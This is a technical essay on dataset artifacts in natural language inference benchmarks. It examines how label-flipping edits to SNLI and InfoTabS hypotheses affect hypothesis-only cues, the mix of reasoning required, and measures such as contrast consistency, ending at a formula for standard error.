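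The hypothesis-only classifier scores 34.3% on the two revised sets combined, just under the score for always guessing the most common label. The revised data still has artifacts, but the combined score doesn't show them because the cues point to the wrong label in one half and the right label in the other.

BERT's scores are harder to interpret. It gets 54.3% on the revised premises, far more than a model that ignores the premise could get, so it must often be using the premise. Its drop from 90.4% could still be partly due to odd revisions. For example, to make "A tall person on a bike" follow from a caption about a tired cyclist, one worker put the cyclist in a "competition for people above 7 ft".

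Training on the revised pairs narrowed BERT's gaps between the three sets. Kaushik and colleagues took this as a sign that the model relied less on artifacts, but later work makes that look optimistic. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, trained RoBERTa on the 8,300 original and revised pairs and on ordinary SNLI samples of the same size. The two versions did about equally well on MultiNLI. The version trained with revised pairs did worse on a test that adds "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, which introduces a negation without changing the label.

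The edits themselves are the likely reason. In *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Joshi and He (2021) found that contradiction was already the most common label for hypotheses containing "no", "not" or "n't" in the original pairs, and its share was even larger in the revised data. Hypotheses whose words nearly all appear in the premise were also labelled entailment more often in the revised data than in the originals. On MultiNLI hypotheses that contain a negation but are not contradictions, RoBERTa scored 55.7% after training on revised pairs and 63.3% after training on the same number of ordinary pairs.

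Joshi and He give a simple model of how this happens. If editors always flip an entailment by inserting a negation, then negation is the only difference between the original and its edited copy, and a model trained on such pairs will learn to rely on negation alone. The risk is smaller for a test set, because nobody trains on it, but if editors always insert negations, a model that has learned to associate negation with contradiction can still get the right answers. Despite their negative result, Huang and colleagues still recommend such edits for test sets.

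### No single word should predict the label

Given the SNLI result, editors need a way to tell whether their edits have removed a cue, reversed it or introduced another. Gardner and colleagues propose the criterion that no single word carry any information about the label, and they use their *z*-statistic as the test. They call a task that meets the criterion a competency problem.

Even weak leanings seem to affect models. Gardner and colleagues gave single-word inputs to an SNLI-trained ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest *z* to the 50 with the lowest. The model gave the label a higher probability for the first group, by 14.7 points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. They acknowledge that one-word inputs are very unnatural, so the figures may not carry over exactly to whole sentences.

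They also worked out when editing removes a bias. They start from their two-label model of a biased writer, whose discards at rate *r* leave a word with a share of 1/(2 − *r*) under the first label. An editor then changes some examples and relabels them. Among the edited examples that contain the word, let *s* be the share whose label changed, and let *e* be the share in which the edit itself inserted the word. If all these quantities are independent of one another, the word's new share under the first label is

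$$p' = \frac{1 - r\left(s - es + \frac{e}{2}\right)}{2 - r}$$

This equals one half in only three cases:

- *r* = 0, so there was no bias to begin with.
- *e* = 1, so the word is never carried over from an original. An editor would have to add every word to every example that lacked it, which makes no sense for language.
- *s* = 1/2, so the label changes in half of the edited examples that contain the word.

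So *s* = 1/2 is the only practical target. An editor who flips every label and leaves the word in place has *s* = 1 and *e* = 0, which gives *p′* = (1 − *r*)/(2 − *r*). For *r* = 0.5, the word's share under the first label falls from two thirds to one third, the same reversal as in the arithmetic of the flip, but for a single word.

The three-label equivalent of changing the label half the time is to keep each label a third of the time and change it to each of the other two a third of the time. The α2 edits change about two thirds of the labels overall, which is the right rate, but they change every entailment and contradiction label and no neutral ones, so the cues don't cancel.

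Gardner and colleagues compared the original and edited versions of two datasets. For BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about paragraphs, the median word had *s* = 0.43. Many words in the original questions leaned toward "yes", and almost none in the edited questions leaned detectably toward either answer. For IMDb, a set of film reviews labeled positive or negative, the editors had flipped every label, and the edited reviews had about as many biased words as the originals. Both results fit the theory, though two datasets are a weak test. The independence assumptions are also very strong. Editors choose which words to change because of the label they want, and Gardner and colleagues say that no human editing could meet the assumptions. They treat the theoretical result as a guideline for monitoring edits.

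### A worked example

Suppose a word occurs in 200 hypotheses, of which 110 are contradictions, 40 entailments and 50 neutral. Its share under contradiction is 0.55, so

$$z = \frac{0.55 - 0.333}{\sqrt{0.333 \times 0.667 / 200}} = 6.5$$

For comparison, a word in SNLI needs a *z* of about 5 to count as an artifact under Gardner and colleagues' strict threshold. Editors now flip all the entailments and contradictions without changing this word, and leave the neutrals alone. The table gives the *z* for each label in the original set, the edited set, and two combinations of them.

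| Set | Contradiction / entailment / neutral | *z*, contradiction | *z*, entailment | *z*, neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 110 / 40 / 50 | 6.5 | −4.0 | −2.5 |
| Edited set alone | 40 / 110 / 50 | −4.0 | 6.5 | −2.5 |
| Both, neutrals counted twice | 150 / 150 / 100 | 1.8 | 1.8 | −3.5 |
| Both, neutrals counted once | 150 / 150 / 50 | 3.8 | 3.8 | −7.6 |

In the edited set, the word is as strong a sign of entailment as it was of contradiction in the originals. A model that learned that the word means contradiction gets 110 of the 200 originals right but only 40 of the edited examples. A model that learned the opposite rule would get 110 of the edited examples right without reading any premise. Fine-tuning on edited examples could teach a model that rule, and a benchmark made up only of edits would reward it.

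When the test set keeps the originals alongside the edits, both rules score the same, 150 out of 400 (37.5%). This is the main reason to save and publish the original wordings, which the α2 release does not include. Each flipped pair also tests whether a model relies on the wording, since a model that gives both versions the same answer must get at least one of them wrong.

Even after pairing, the word remains a cue that the hypothesis is not neutral, however the neutrals are counted, and counting each neutral once makes the cue stronger. The whole classifier likewise stays far above chance, averaging 50% across the originals (61.7%) and the edits (38.3%), because its 65% accuracy on neutrals is unchanged. Only edits that change labels to and from neutral, like those on SNLI, can weaken this cue.

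The *z* values for the combined sets are rough, because the test assumes independent examples and an edited copy depends on its original. They are still useful for finding words to re-examine.

### Can any set be free of cues?

The strongest objection to all this is that there will always be another cue. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) points out that balancing single words leaves cues in pairs of words. Its example is a sentiment dataset of four texts, in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Every word occurs once with each label, so the set meets the single-word criterion. A model can still memorize the four pairs, and it will then label "not very good" positive because it contains "very good".

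Balancing word pairs as well would call for balancing triples next, and so on, until every combination of words is equally common under every label and nothing is left to learn. They illustrate this with the exclusive-or function, which outputs 1 when its two binary inputs differ. Neither input alone predicts the output, but the pair determines it, so if the pair were balanced too, no model could learn the function. They also doubt that full balance is desirable, because readers rely on default assumptions (that people like getting presents, for example) whenever a text leaves something out.

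Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, makes a different argument against the criterion. In a toy grammar that generates short restaurant reviews, single words carry no information about the sentiment only if positive and negative reviews mention each food equally often and use negation exactly half the time. Each further rule in the grammar adds more such conditions, so in real language almost every word will be informative. Eisenstein concludes that people who know the task must decide which correlations are harmful. If pizza gets better reviews than sushi, the correlation is harmful, because changing the dish would not change the sentiment of the sentence. The correlation between "delicious" and praise is different, because changing that word can change the sentiment.

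These arguments are convincing about training data. They have less force against a test set, for two reasons.

No model has to learn the task from a test set, so the test set can keep some cues as long as the ones a model picked up in training don't lead to the right answers. Gardner and colleagues similarly suggest using different procedures for the training and test data, to minimize the correlation between features of the training data and labels of the test data. Schwartz and Stanovsky grant that balancing removes some spurious correlations and can improve generalization, and they urge researchers to build large test sets instead of large training sets.

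Reif and Schwartz (2023) later took this idea further in *Fighting Bias with Bias*. They accept that some biases will always remain and propose strengthening them in the training data. They keep only the training examples that follow the usual cues and only the test examples that go against them. On three natural language inference datasets and one duplicate-question dataset, removing the exceptions from training lowered accuracy on the exceptional test items by 10 to 32 points on average, depending on how they identified the exceptions. Like a flipped set, their test sets contain many cues that suggest the wrong label.

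The second reason is specific to natural language inference. The label depends on two texts, so a dataset can balance one of them completely and still pose a task. The revised premises for SNLI come close to doing this. Each hypothesis appears with three premises, the original and two revisions, and has a different label with each. Any rule that uses only the hypothesis, however many words it combines, therefore gets exactly one of the three right. As expected, the hypothesis-only classifier's scores of 69.0%, 15.4% and 15.4% average 33.3%. This balance is lost when editors rewrite the hypotheses, because every rewritten hypothesis is a new text with its own cues.

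The guarantee doesn't cover cues that involve both sentences, such as the number of words they share. When the premise is a table, the editor would also have to change facts, for example by shortening *In Rainbows* to 38 minutes so that "less than 40 minutes long" becomes true. The table could then conflict with what a model remembers about the album. Rewriting the hypothesis lets some cues back in, but it leaves the real tables unchanged, which is a good reason for the α2 design.

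A model's failures on edited hypotheses are harder to interpret when the shortcut word is relevant to the label. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) distinguishes words that are irrelevant to the label from words that are necessary but not sufficient for it. A film director's name is irrelevant to whether a review is positive, but the word "not" in a hypothesis usually matters a great deal, and a model that ignored it would be worse. A test therefore has to check whether the model uses anything else, so the tester must keep the word and change its surroundings, which introduces new material.

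One shortcut is to treat shared words as a sign of entailment. After training on MultiNLI, RoBERTa-Large correctly labeled 93.6% of the MultiNLI pairs that contradict this shortcut, but only 56.2% of the pairs in HANS, a test set built to contradict it. Many HANS sentences use constructions that are rare in MultiNLI, such as "The senators were helped by the managers", so unfamiliar grammar, rather than the shortcut, probably explains some of the difference.

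## Keeping the reasoning the same as in the training data

A model can fail on an edited hypothesis because it relied on a shortcut or because the edit requires a skill it wasn't trained on. For example, an editor might change "In Rainbows came out in October 2007" to "In Rainbows came out on the 300th day of 2007". The label flips as planned, since the album came out on 10 October, the 283rd day, but a model that gets the new sentence wrong may be bad at counting days rather than relying on a shortcut.

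### What a fair test requires

Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019), in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*, call a test fair only if the training data is sufficient for the generalization being tested. Otherwise a failure may come from a gap in the data that no model could have overcome. For tasks that combine parts step by step, such as working out whether a logical formula is true, they require the training data to include every operation applied to every input it can receive. Learning "if p then q" requires examples of all four combinations of true and false, and learning "not" requires examples of both truth values. In their small example, four of the eight possible formulas cover all these cases, so a test on the other four is fair. Some earlier studies tested models on a whole pattern of reasoning that was absent from their training, which is unfair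 by this standard.

There is no way to prove that a test set of free-form English hypotheses is fair. Applying the fairness standard word by word would also rule out all label-flipping edits. In SNLI, every hypothesis with "Nobody" is a contradiction, so a model trained only on SNLI gets no entailed examples with that word, and under this standard its errors on them wouldn't count against it. But the edits are meant to expose that gap. A workable compromise is to let the edits break the link between words and labels while keeping the kinds of inference within the range of the training data, which requires some way of sorting inferences into kinds.

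### Fourteen kinds of reasoning

For InfoTabS, Gupta and colleagues adapted a list of reasoning categories from GLUE, a suite of language-understanding tests, and added categories for tables. Edits that flip the label mostly involve the six categories in the table below. The sentences about *In Rainbows* are illustrations.

| Category | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal | any inference about time, including arithmetic on dates and durations | "In Rainbows was released a few weeks before Halloween." |
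| Numerical | counting, ranking, intervals, units, comparisons of numbers | "In Rainbows has four genres." |
| Negation | an explicit "not", or a prefix such as "un-" | "In Rainbows is not a jazz album." |
| Quantification | words such as "every", "most", "some" and "at least" | "Most of the genres of In Rainbows are kinds of rock." |
| Lexical | word meanings that hold in any context | "alive" contradicts "dead" |
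| Multi-row | inferences that need more than one row | "In Rainbows came out less than a year after recording ended." |

Of the other eight categories, simple lookup restates a row, and entity type means recognizing what the table describes (a row called "Medium" suggests a painting). Named entities covers variants of a name, such as an acronym and its expansion. Coreference links a phrase like "a son" to a name in the table. Syntactic alternation rearranges a phrase, and ellipsis leaves part of the sentence unsaid. Knowledge and common sense covers widely known facts from outside the table. Subjective or out-of-table covers opinions, such as "Chennai is a very good city", and obscure facts. It is typical of neutral hypotheses.

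One hypothesis can belong to several categories. For example, judging "Steven Spielberg was born in the winter of 1946" requires temporal reasoning about a December date and the knowledge that Ohio is in the northern hemisphere.

### Which test sets the annotators covered

Three graduate students discussed the definitions over several rounds, independently labeled the kinds of reasoning needed for 160 pairs from the development set and 160 from α3, and then settled the edge cases. The development pairs needed 2.32 kinds of reasoning on average, and the α3 pairs needed 1.79. Nearly half of the development pairs (48.75%) required knowledge or common sense, compared with 25.72% in MultiNLI. Few pairs were simple lookups or contradictions made with a simple negation.

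Nobody annotated the kinds of reasoning that α2 requires. Gupta and colleagues write that its provenance ensures that they are similar to those in α1 and the development set. "Ensures" is too strong, because the provenance concerns the hypotheses before experts edited them. α1 has no annotations either, so its own similarity to the development set also rests on where its tables and hypotheses came from. The 160 annotated pairs give only a rough profile, since a category that occurs in 20% of pairs has a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

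If the edited test set has a different mix of reasoning types from the training data, scores could change for reasons unrelated to shortcuts. In the error analysis in *Enhancing Tabular Reasoning with Pattern Exploiting Training*, the model came close to human scores on numerical, lexical and entity-type reasoning, but both people and the model had trouble with negation and simple lookup.

### Checking the match on α2

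The appendix to the InfoTabS paper has statistics that allow a partial check.

| | Training | α1 | α2 | α3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses from workers who also wrote training hypotheses (%) | – | 100 | 99.8 | 91.5 |
| Average words per hypothesis | 9.7 | 9.9 | 9.4 | 10.1 |
| Average rows per table | 8.8 | 8.8 | 8.8 | 13.1 |
| Distinct row keys that also occur in training (%) | – | 67 | 82 | 23 |
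| Tables about people other than musicians (%) | 23.7 | 28.5 | 35.5 | 0 |
| Tables about musicians (%) | 14.7 | 18.5 | 22.5 | 0 |
| Tables about sports (%) | 4.6 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |

The writers are almost all the same people, and the tables are equally long. The α2 hypotheses are about half a word shorter than those in α1. With 1,800 hypotheses in each set, the difference is probably real, but it is small compared with the standard deviation of about three words.

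The topics match less well. People and musicians account for 58% of the α2 tables, 47% of the α1 tables and 38% of the training tables. A random draw of 200 tables from the training mix would contain about 47 on people other than musicians. α2 has 71, which is too many to be chance, and it has no tables on sports.

Tables on different topics support different inferences. *Realistic Data Augmentation Framework for Enhancing Tabular Reasoning* (2022) describes AUTO-TNLI, a dataset whose hypotheses are generated from templates. Annotators sorted the templates into the 14 InfoTabS reasoning categories, and the average frequency of these categories was highest for tables about cities, followed by people. So α2 may well require a somewhat different mix of reasoning from the training data, even before any edits.

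The effect on the comparison with α1 is probably small, though. If a model scored 10 points lower on tables about people than on other tables, the share of such tables being 11 percentage points higher in α2 would lower the model's average score by only about 1.1 points.

The experts didn't edit the neutral hypotheses, so comparing these across α1 and α2 tests whether the two sets differed before editing. Gupta and colleagues measured the word overlap between each hypothesis and its table, ignoring words such as "the". For neutrals, the overlap averages 0.49 in α2 and 0.44 in α1. Editing can't have caused this gap, so the tables or the writing must have differed from the start, which makes α1 an imperfect stand-in for the unedited α2.

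Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2022) made the one direct measurement on the edited hypotheses. In *Right for the Right Reason*, they trained a RoBERTa-Large classifier to pick out the table rows needed to judge a hypothesis. The classifier's F1 score was 84.49% on α1 and 86.58% on α2, compared with 88.62% and 89.23% for people. Finding the evidence is therefore no harder after the edits, as one would expect if most edits leave the relevant rows unchanged. But this tests only the first step of the reasoning. Changing "released in 2007" to "not released in 2007" adds a negation but leaves the relevant row the same, so the measurement would miss it. They also state that the hypotheses in α1 and α2 need similar types of reasoning, but they don't annotate the types.

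### Models that never saw InfoTabS

A better check on difficulty is to use models that could not have learned InfoTabS's artifacts. If α2 needs harder reasoning than α1, these models should do worse on it too. Gupta and colleagues (2020) trained RoBERTa-Large on SNLI and on MultiNLI, then tested it on InfoTabS with no further training. It had scored about 93% and 89% on the SNLI and MultiNLI test sets, respectively. For InfoTabS, they gave it either the whole table, written as a paragraph, or only the row closest in wording to the hypothesis.

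| Training data | Premise | α1 (%) | α2 (%) | α3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | whole table | 53.55 | 53.66 | 46.01 |
| MultiNLI | whole table | 53.83 | 55.33 | 47.28 |
| SNLI | closest row | 47.50 | 49.44 | 46.44 |
| MultiNLI | closest row | 44.67 | 46.88 | 44.01 |

Accuracy does not fall from α1 to α2 in any of the four comparisons. Gupta and colleagues use these results only to show that existing models do badly on tables, but the results are also the paper's best evidence that the edits did not make the task harder.

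The scores are low, however, and a model that can't do a task is a poor test of whether the task got harder. If a model guesses evenly among the three labels whenever it can't work out the answer, an accuracy of 54% means that it works out roughly 30% of the items. RoBERTa-Large trained on InfoTabS falls from 74.9% on α1 to 65.6% on α2, so by the same calculation the share of items it works out falls from 62% to 48%, a loss of between a fifth and a quarter. If harder reasoning caused all of that loss, the SNLI and MultiNLI models should lose a similar share and score about 49% on α2. They scored 53.7% and 55.3%, and the standard error of the difference between two test sets is about 1.7 points, so harder reasoning is unlikely to explain the whole drop. The control could still miss a smaller increase in difficulty, since losing a tenth of the items they work out would lower these models' accuracy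 by only 2 points.

The control models also use shortcuts, such as treating negation as a sign of contradiction. When the α2 experts made a contradiction by adding a negative word, this shortcut would give the right answer and could hide an increase in difficulty. A hypothesis-only classifier trained on SNLI and run on both test sets would show whether this happened.

### α3 as the contrast case

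The control results are quite different on α3. With the whole table as the premise, the SNLI model scores 7.5 points lower on α3 than on α1, and the MultiNLI model 6.6 points lower. α3 is therefore harder even for models that never learned InfoTabS's artifacts, so artifacts alone can't explain a low score on it.

The α3 tables cover unfamiliar topics. Diseases make up 20% of the tables, festivals 17%, bus and train lines 15%, and exams 8%, though elements and cars appear in the topic lists of both α3 and the other splits. Only 94 of α3's 409 distinct row keys occur in the training tables. The mix of reasoning changes as well, because writers can say little about time when a table has no dates.

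The α3 hypotheses need fewer kinds of reasoning on average than those in the development set, so the extra difficulty probably has another cause, likely table length. Some of the longer tables have more tokens than the models can read, and when the control models saw only the closest row, their scores fell by only about 1 point between α1 and α3. The row classifier has to search the longer tables, and its score fell to 72.61% on α3, while people stayed at 88.56%.

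### Edits that change the kind of reasoning

Even when the tables and writers match, one careless edit can move a hypothesis into another reasoning category. The examples below use the InfoTabS definitions, under which durations count as temporal.

| Original hypothesis | Edit | Reasoning before | Reasoning after |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It took over two years to record In Rainbows." | "over" → "under" | temporal | temporal |
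| "It took over two years to record In Rainbows." | "took" → "did not take" | temporal | temporal, negation |
| "In Rainbows is less than 40 minutes long." | "less than 40 minutes" → "42 minutes and 39 seconds" | temporal | simple lookup |
| "In Rainbows came out less than a year after recording ended." | "recording ended" → "the 2004 Olympics" | temporal, multi-row | temporal, knowledge |

All four edits flip the label, but only the first keeps the reasoning the same. Replacing the number in the third row makes the item easier because the new sentence copies the table. The last edit makes one row unnecessary and adds a fact from outside the table.

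Adding "not" is the most tempting of these edits because it takes little thought. Gupta and colleagues (2021) used it in their test set, where they changed a contradiction into an entailment by writing "Breakfast in America was *not* released towards the end of 1979". The InfoTabS instructions discouraged workers from adding "not", so a test set full of such edits would test a skill that the training data rarely requires.

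Reasoning about negation does seem to be a separate skill. Hossain, Kovatchev and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of Natural Language Inference Benchmarks through the Lens of Negation*, found negation in only 1.19% of SNLI sentences, compared with more than 17% in most collections of general English. They took 1,500 pairs from three benchmarks and added "not" to the main verb of the premise, the hypothesis or both. Annotators had to relabel the pairs, because the old label does not determine the new one. For example, "Young man walking dog" contradicts "The man is walking his cat" and entails "The man is not walking his cat", but if the premise is negated too, the pair is neutral. Models trained on the original benchmarks struggled with the new pairs.

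Hossain, Chinnappa and Blanco (2022), in *An Analysis of Negation in Natural Language Understanding Corpora*, separated negations that affect the correct answer from those a reader could ignore. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, RoBERTa's F1 score was 0.62 when the negation could be ignored and 0.47 when it mattered. The gap was larger on QNLI, where the task is to decide whether a text answers a question, but only about 20 QNLI items had a negation that mattered.

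Newer models still have trouble with some forms of negation. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026), Yoon, Lim and colleagues asked eight models questions such as "What is *not* the capital of Spain?" When a model had answered the original question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated one 37–71% of the time, depending on the model. The rate was about 40% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna. However, *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models scoring above 90% overall on a set of inference patterns generally handled negation well, although GPT-4o fell to chance or below on three patterns. These patterns are closer to natural language inference than Yoon and colleagues' questions, which require a model to come up with a new answer. So adding "not" may no longer cause errors in the strongest models on an inference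 test, but it could still distort a comparison that includes weaker ones.

### What a benchmark builder can check

Test set builders who have saved the original hypotheses can ask annotators to list the kinds of reasoning that the original and edited versions each require, without telling them which came first. Where the lists differ, the editor can redo the edit or report the item separately. If a sample of 160 pairs contains no changes in the kinds of reasoning, the true rate of such changes is probably below 2%.

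Editors can prevent most changes in the type of reasoning by altering only what the sentence already contains, for example by reversing a comparison of dates or replacing "some" with "none". The 2021 study organized its edits this way, as changes to names, descriptive phrases, negations, numbers, times and quantifiers. It describes the α2 edits as minor changes to function words, which fits the published example of "in" becoming "before". If most α2 edits are like that one, the reasoning stayed largely the same.

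Using only a few safe edits can make the labels easy to guess. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, found that 35% of the hypotheses in an automatically built set of numerical items contained "more than" or "less than", and that 95% of those were neutral. Three simple rules correctly labeled more than 80% of the set without doing the arithmetic it was supposed to test.

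Edited hypotheses can also differ in difficulty from the training data even when they need the same category of reasoning. The film *Bridesmaids* runs for 125 minutes, so "Bridesmaids has a running time of over 3 hrs" is a contradiction. Changing 3 to either 2 or 1 makes it an entailment. All three versions need temporal reasoning, but the version with 2 hours depends on a difference of five minutes, while the version with 1 hour is obvious. The 2021 study found that halving or doubling the true number usually gave the intended label, which gives editors a reason to make large changes. If the original hypotheses have narrower margins, such edits will make the test easier than the training data.

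## Scoring an edited test set and what trained models scored

RoBERTa-Large, trained on InfoTabS with each table written out as a paragraph, scored 65.55% on α2. That score means little on its own, and it looks rather different depending on whether it is compared with the same model's score on ordinary items, the score of a model that never sees the right table, or the score of people.

### The gap between the two sets

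The simplest measure is accuracy on the ordinary set minus accuracy on the edited one. Gupta and colleagues trained several models on InfoTabS and averaged each score over three training runs. They tried different ways of writing the tables. In the paragraph format, a template turns every row into a sentence, such as "The Producer of In Rainbows are Nigel Godrich." The structured format lists keys and values, with semicolons between the rows.

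| Model | Input | α1 (%) | α2 (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | paragraph | 59.17 | 46.44 | 12.7 |
| BERT-Base | paragraph | 63.54 | 52.57 | 11.0 |
| RoBERTa-Base | paragraph | 66.98 | 56.87 | 10.1 |
| RoBERTa-Large | paragraph | 74.88 | 65.55 | 9.3 |
| RoBERTa-Large | structured | 75.06 | 69.02 | 6.0 |
| RoBERTa-Large | wrong table | 65.11 | 52.55 | 12.6 |
| People (majority of five) | table | 84.04 | 83.88 | 0.2 |

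These results are from 2020, and the models are small by current standards. Every model's score dropped far more on α2 than people's did. The two formats for RoBERTa-Large scored about the same on α1 and clearly differed only on α2.

The gap is a poor way to rank models, though. A model that guesses at random has no gap, and a weak model can have a smaller gap than a strong one. When RoBERTa-Large was given only the table row closest in wording to the hypothesis, its gap was 8.2 points, smaller than when it was given the whole paragraph, but it was 8 points less accurate on α2. The gap should always be reported with the α2 score.

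### Comparing with no premise and with people

The paragraph model beats the premise-free baseline that Gupta and colleagues recommend (the "wrong table" row above) by 9.8 points on α1 and 13.0 points on α2. Its raw accuracy is lower on α2, but its benefit from the table is more visible there because artifacts help less.

BERT-Base scored 63.54% on α1 with the tables and 63.45% with the hypotheses alone, so the ordinary test set gives no sign that the model used the tables. On α2, the tables raised its score by only about 3 points, from 49.65% to 52.57%.

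The human scores in the table are based on majority votes, which cancel out individual annotators' mistakes. Single annotators matched the gold label on 78.52% of the α1 judgments and 77.74% of the α2 judgments. A model gives one answer per item, so the individual scores seem the fairer standard for claiming that a model has matched people, while the majority scores are a better guide to how much models can still improve.

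People's scores can also help show whether the edits made items harder or noisier. For four of their contrast-set datasets, Gardner and colleagues had researchers who had not written the edits answer at least 100 original items and the same number of edited ones. These researchers' scores fell by 0.4 to 3.0 points on three datasets, but from 95.2% to 88.4% on Quoref, a reading-comprehension benchmark. The model's score on Quoref fell by 15.1 points, presumably in part because the edited items were harder or noisier.

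The baseline and the human score can be combined. Suppose that a model works out a share *s* of the items and is then as accurate as people (*H*), and that it answers the rest from artifacts, with the accuracy of the premise-free model (*F*). Its accuracy is

$$A = sH + (1 - s)F, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s = \frac{A - F}{H - F}$$

For the paragraph model, *s* is 52% on α1 and 41% on α2. For the structured model, it is 53% on both. On this simple account, the structured model uses the table equally well on both sets, and its 6-point gap is what we would expect if it guesses from artifacts whenever it can't work out the answer. The gap would then shrink as a model gets better at the task, even if the way it guesses from artifacts never changes.

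I would not rely much on the exact shares. Their standard error from sampling alone is roughly 8 points on α1 and 5 on α2, and the calculation assumes that the items a model solves are no easier to guess than the others.

### Where the loss falls

An F1 score for each label shows more than the overall accuracy. For a given label, precision is the share of the model's answers with that label that are correct, recall is the share of the items with that label that it finds, and F1 combines them:

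$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

| Gold label | Paragraph, α1 | Paragraph, α2 | Structured, α1 | Structured, α2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 74.69 | 57.06 | 76.43 | 55.34 |
| Contradiction | 69.85 | 62.14 | 73.07 | 64.44 |
| Neutral | 77.85 | 80.36 | 80.34 | 80.83 |

Accuracy did not drop on the neutral hypotheses, which nobody edited. *Realistic Data Augmentation Framework for Enhancing Tabular Reasoning* supports this, reporting that a classifier that only had to separate neutral hypotheses from the rest scored 82.94% on α1 and 85.33% on α2. Nearly all of the lost accuracy is therefore in telling entailments from contradictions.

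A pooled score understates the failure because the edits could hardly have affected the neutral items, which are a third of the set. If accuracy on neutrals is the same on both sets, the paragraph model's overall loss of 9.3 points means it lost 14 points on the other two thirds.

The score for entailment falls much further than the score for contradiction, by 17.6 points against 7.7 with the paragraph format. One possible reason is that some edits toward contradiction added a cue for it, such as "never". F1 isn't enough to test this, because calling an entailment a contradiction lowers both recall for entailment and precision for contradiction. A table that counts every combination of gold label and predicted label would help more.

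The F1 scores also cast some doubt on the structured format's lead. Its accuracy on α2 is 3.5 points higher, but its three F1 scores average 66.9%, against 66.5% for the paragraph format. This average is usually close to accuracy when labels are balanced. The F1 scores may come from a single training run, in which case the lead probably varies a lot between runs.

### Contrast consistency

All of these measures treat items separately. If each edited hypothesis still has its original beside it, there is a stricter test, which is whether the model gets both right. Contrast consistency is the share of contrast sets in which a model gets every item right. In the notation of Johnson and Marasović (2023), in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*,

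$$\text{consistency} = \frac{|\{B \in \mathcal{B} : \hat{y}(x) = y(x) \text{ for every } x \in B\}|}{|\mathcal{B}|}$$

where $\mathcal{B}$ is the collection of contrast sets, $\hat{y}(x)$ is the model's label for item *x* and $y(x)$ is the gold label.

The made-up example below uses the *In Rainbows* table, with E for entailment and C for contradiction. Each pair lists the label for the original hypothesis, then the label for the edited one.

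| Original hypothesis | Edit | Gold labels | Model's labels | Both right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It took over two years to record In Rainbows." | "over" → "under" | E, C | E, E | no |
| "In Rainbows is less than 40 minutes long." | "less" → "more" | C, E | C, C | no |
| "In Rainbows was released a few weeks before Halloween." | "before" → "after" | E, C | E, E | no |
| "Nigel Godrich produced In Rainbows." | "Nigel Godrich" → "Brian Eno" | E, C | E, C | yes |
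| "In Rainbows came out in 2007." | "2007" → "2009" | E, C | E, C | yes |

The model gets all five originals right, so it would score 100% on an ordinary test set. It scores 70% over all ten items, but its consistency is only 40% because it gets both versions right in two of the five pairs. It can match names and years against the table, but it ignores the words that carry the comparison in the other three hypotheses. A model that always gave both versions the same label, and got one of each flipped pair right, would score 50% on those pairs and have a consistency of zero.

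Accuracy limits consistency. A model that gives *a* correct answers out of 2*n* on *n* pairs can get at most *a*/2 pairs (rounded down) fully right. It must get at least *a* − *n* fully right, because each wrong answer can spoil only one pair. In the example, seven correct answers allow two or three consistent pairs, and the model has two, the fewest its accuracy permits.

Johnson and Marasović go on to ask how likely each possible value would be if the correct answers fell at random among the items. The probability of *c* consistent pairs is

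$$P(c \mid a) = \frac{\binom{n}{c}\binom{n-c}{a-2c}\,2^{a-2c}}{\binom{2n}{a}}$$

The numerator counts the ways to choose the consistent pairs, then the pairs with one right answer, and then which answer is right in each of those. Five pairs with seven correct answers can be arranged in 120 ways, 80 with two consistent pairs and 40 with three. Relative consistency is the probability of a value no higher than the observed one. If two consistent pairs are observed, it is 80/120, or 67%. Five pairs are far too few for this to mean much.

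Relative consistency becomes informative with more pairs. In two of the contrast-set experiments by Gardner and colleagues, consistency was nearly the same, at 17.3% for a grammatical parser and 17.6% for a reading-comprehension model on the ROPES dataset. But the parser's accuracy was 55.3% and the other model's only 40.1%. Relative consistency is close to zero for the parser and 97.8% for the ROPES model. The parser had to decide, for example, whether "with" belongs to "demanded" or to "talks" in "They demanded talks with great urgency", and it nearly always gave the same answer whatever followed "with", which is the kind of shortcut that flipped labels should expose.

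A high relative consistency is weaker evidence than a low one. Johnson and Marasović acknowledge that the formula assumes all items are equally difficult. In practice, two items about the same passage tend to be hard or easy together, which raises consistency even in a model with no special ability to tell them apart.

Consistency also depends on how many items each set contains. If a model has an 80% chance of getting each item right, independent of the others, it gets 64% of pairs fully right but 26% of sets of six. Gardner and colleagues made nearly five edits per original for BoolQ and one per original for IMDb, so the consistency scores of 59.0% on BoolQ and 77.8% on IMDb are not comparable.

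None of this works on α2, because the public release leaves out the unedited hypotheses. At least one of them appears beside its edited version in an appendix to *Incorporating External Knowledge to Enhance Tabular Reasoning* (Neeraja, Gupta and Srikumar, 2021). The α2 hypothesis says that the actress Janet Leigh's career "spanned under 55 years", and the original has "over" instead of "under". The table lists Leigh as active from 1947 to 2004. A RoBERTa-Large model trained only on InfoTabS labeled both versions as entailments.

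How often that happens across α2 is unknown. If we take the average published F1 of the two edited labels as a rough stand-in for accuracy, the paragraph model gets about 72% of the originals and 60% of the edited versions right, so its consistency on those pairs could be anywhere from 32% to 60%.

### How much of a gap is noise

A test set is a sample of the items that its builders could have written, so every score has a margin of error. For a model with accuracy *p* on *n* independent items, the standard error is

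$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

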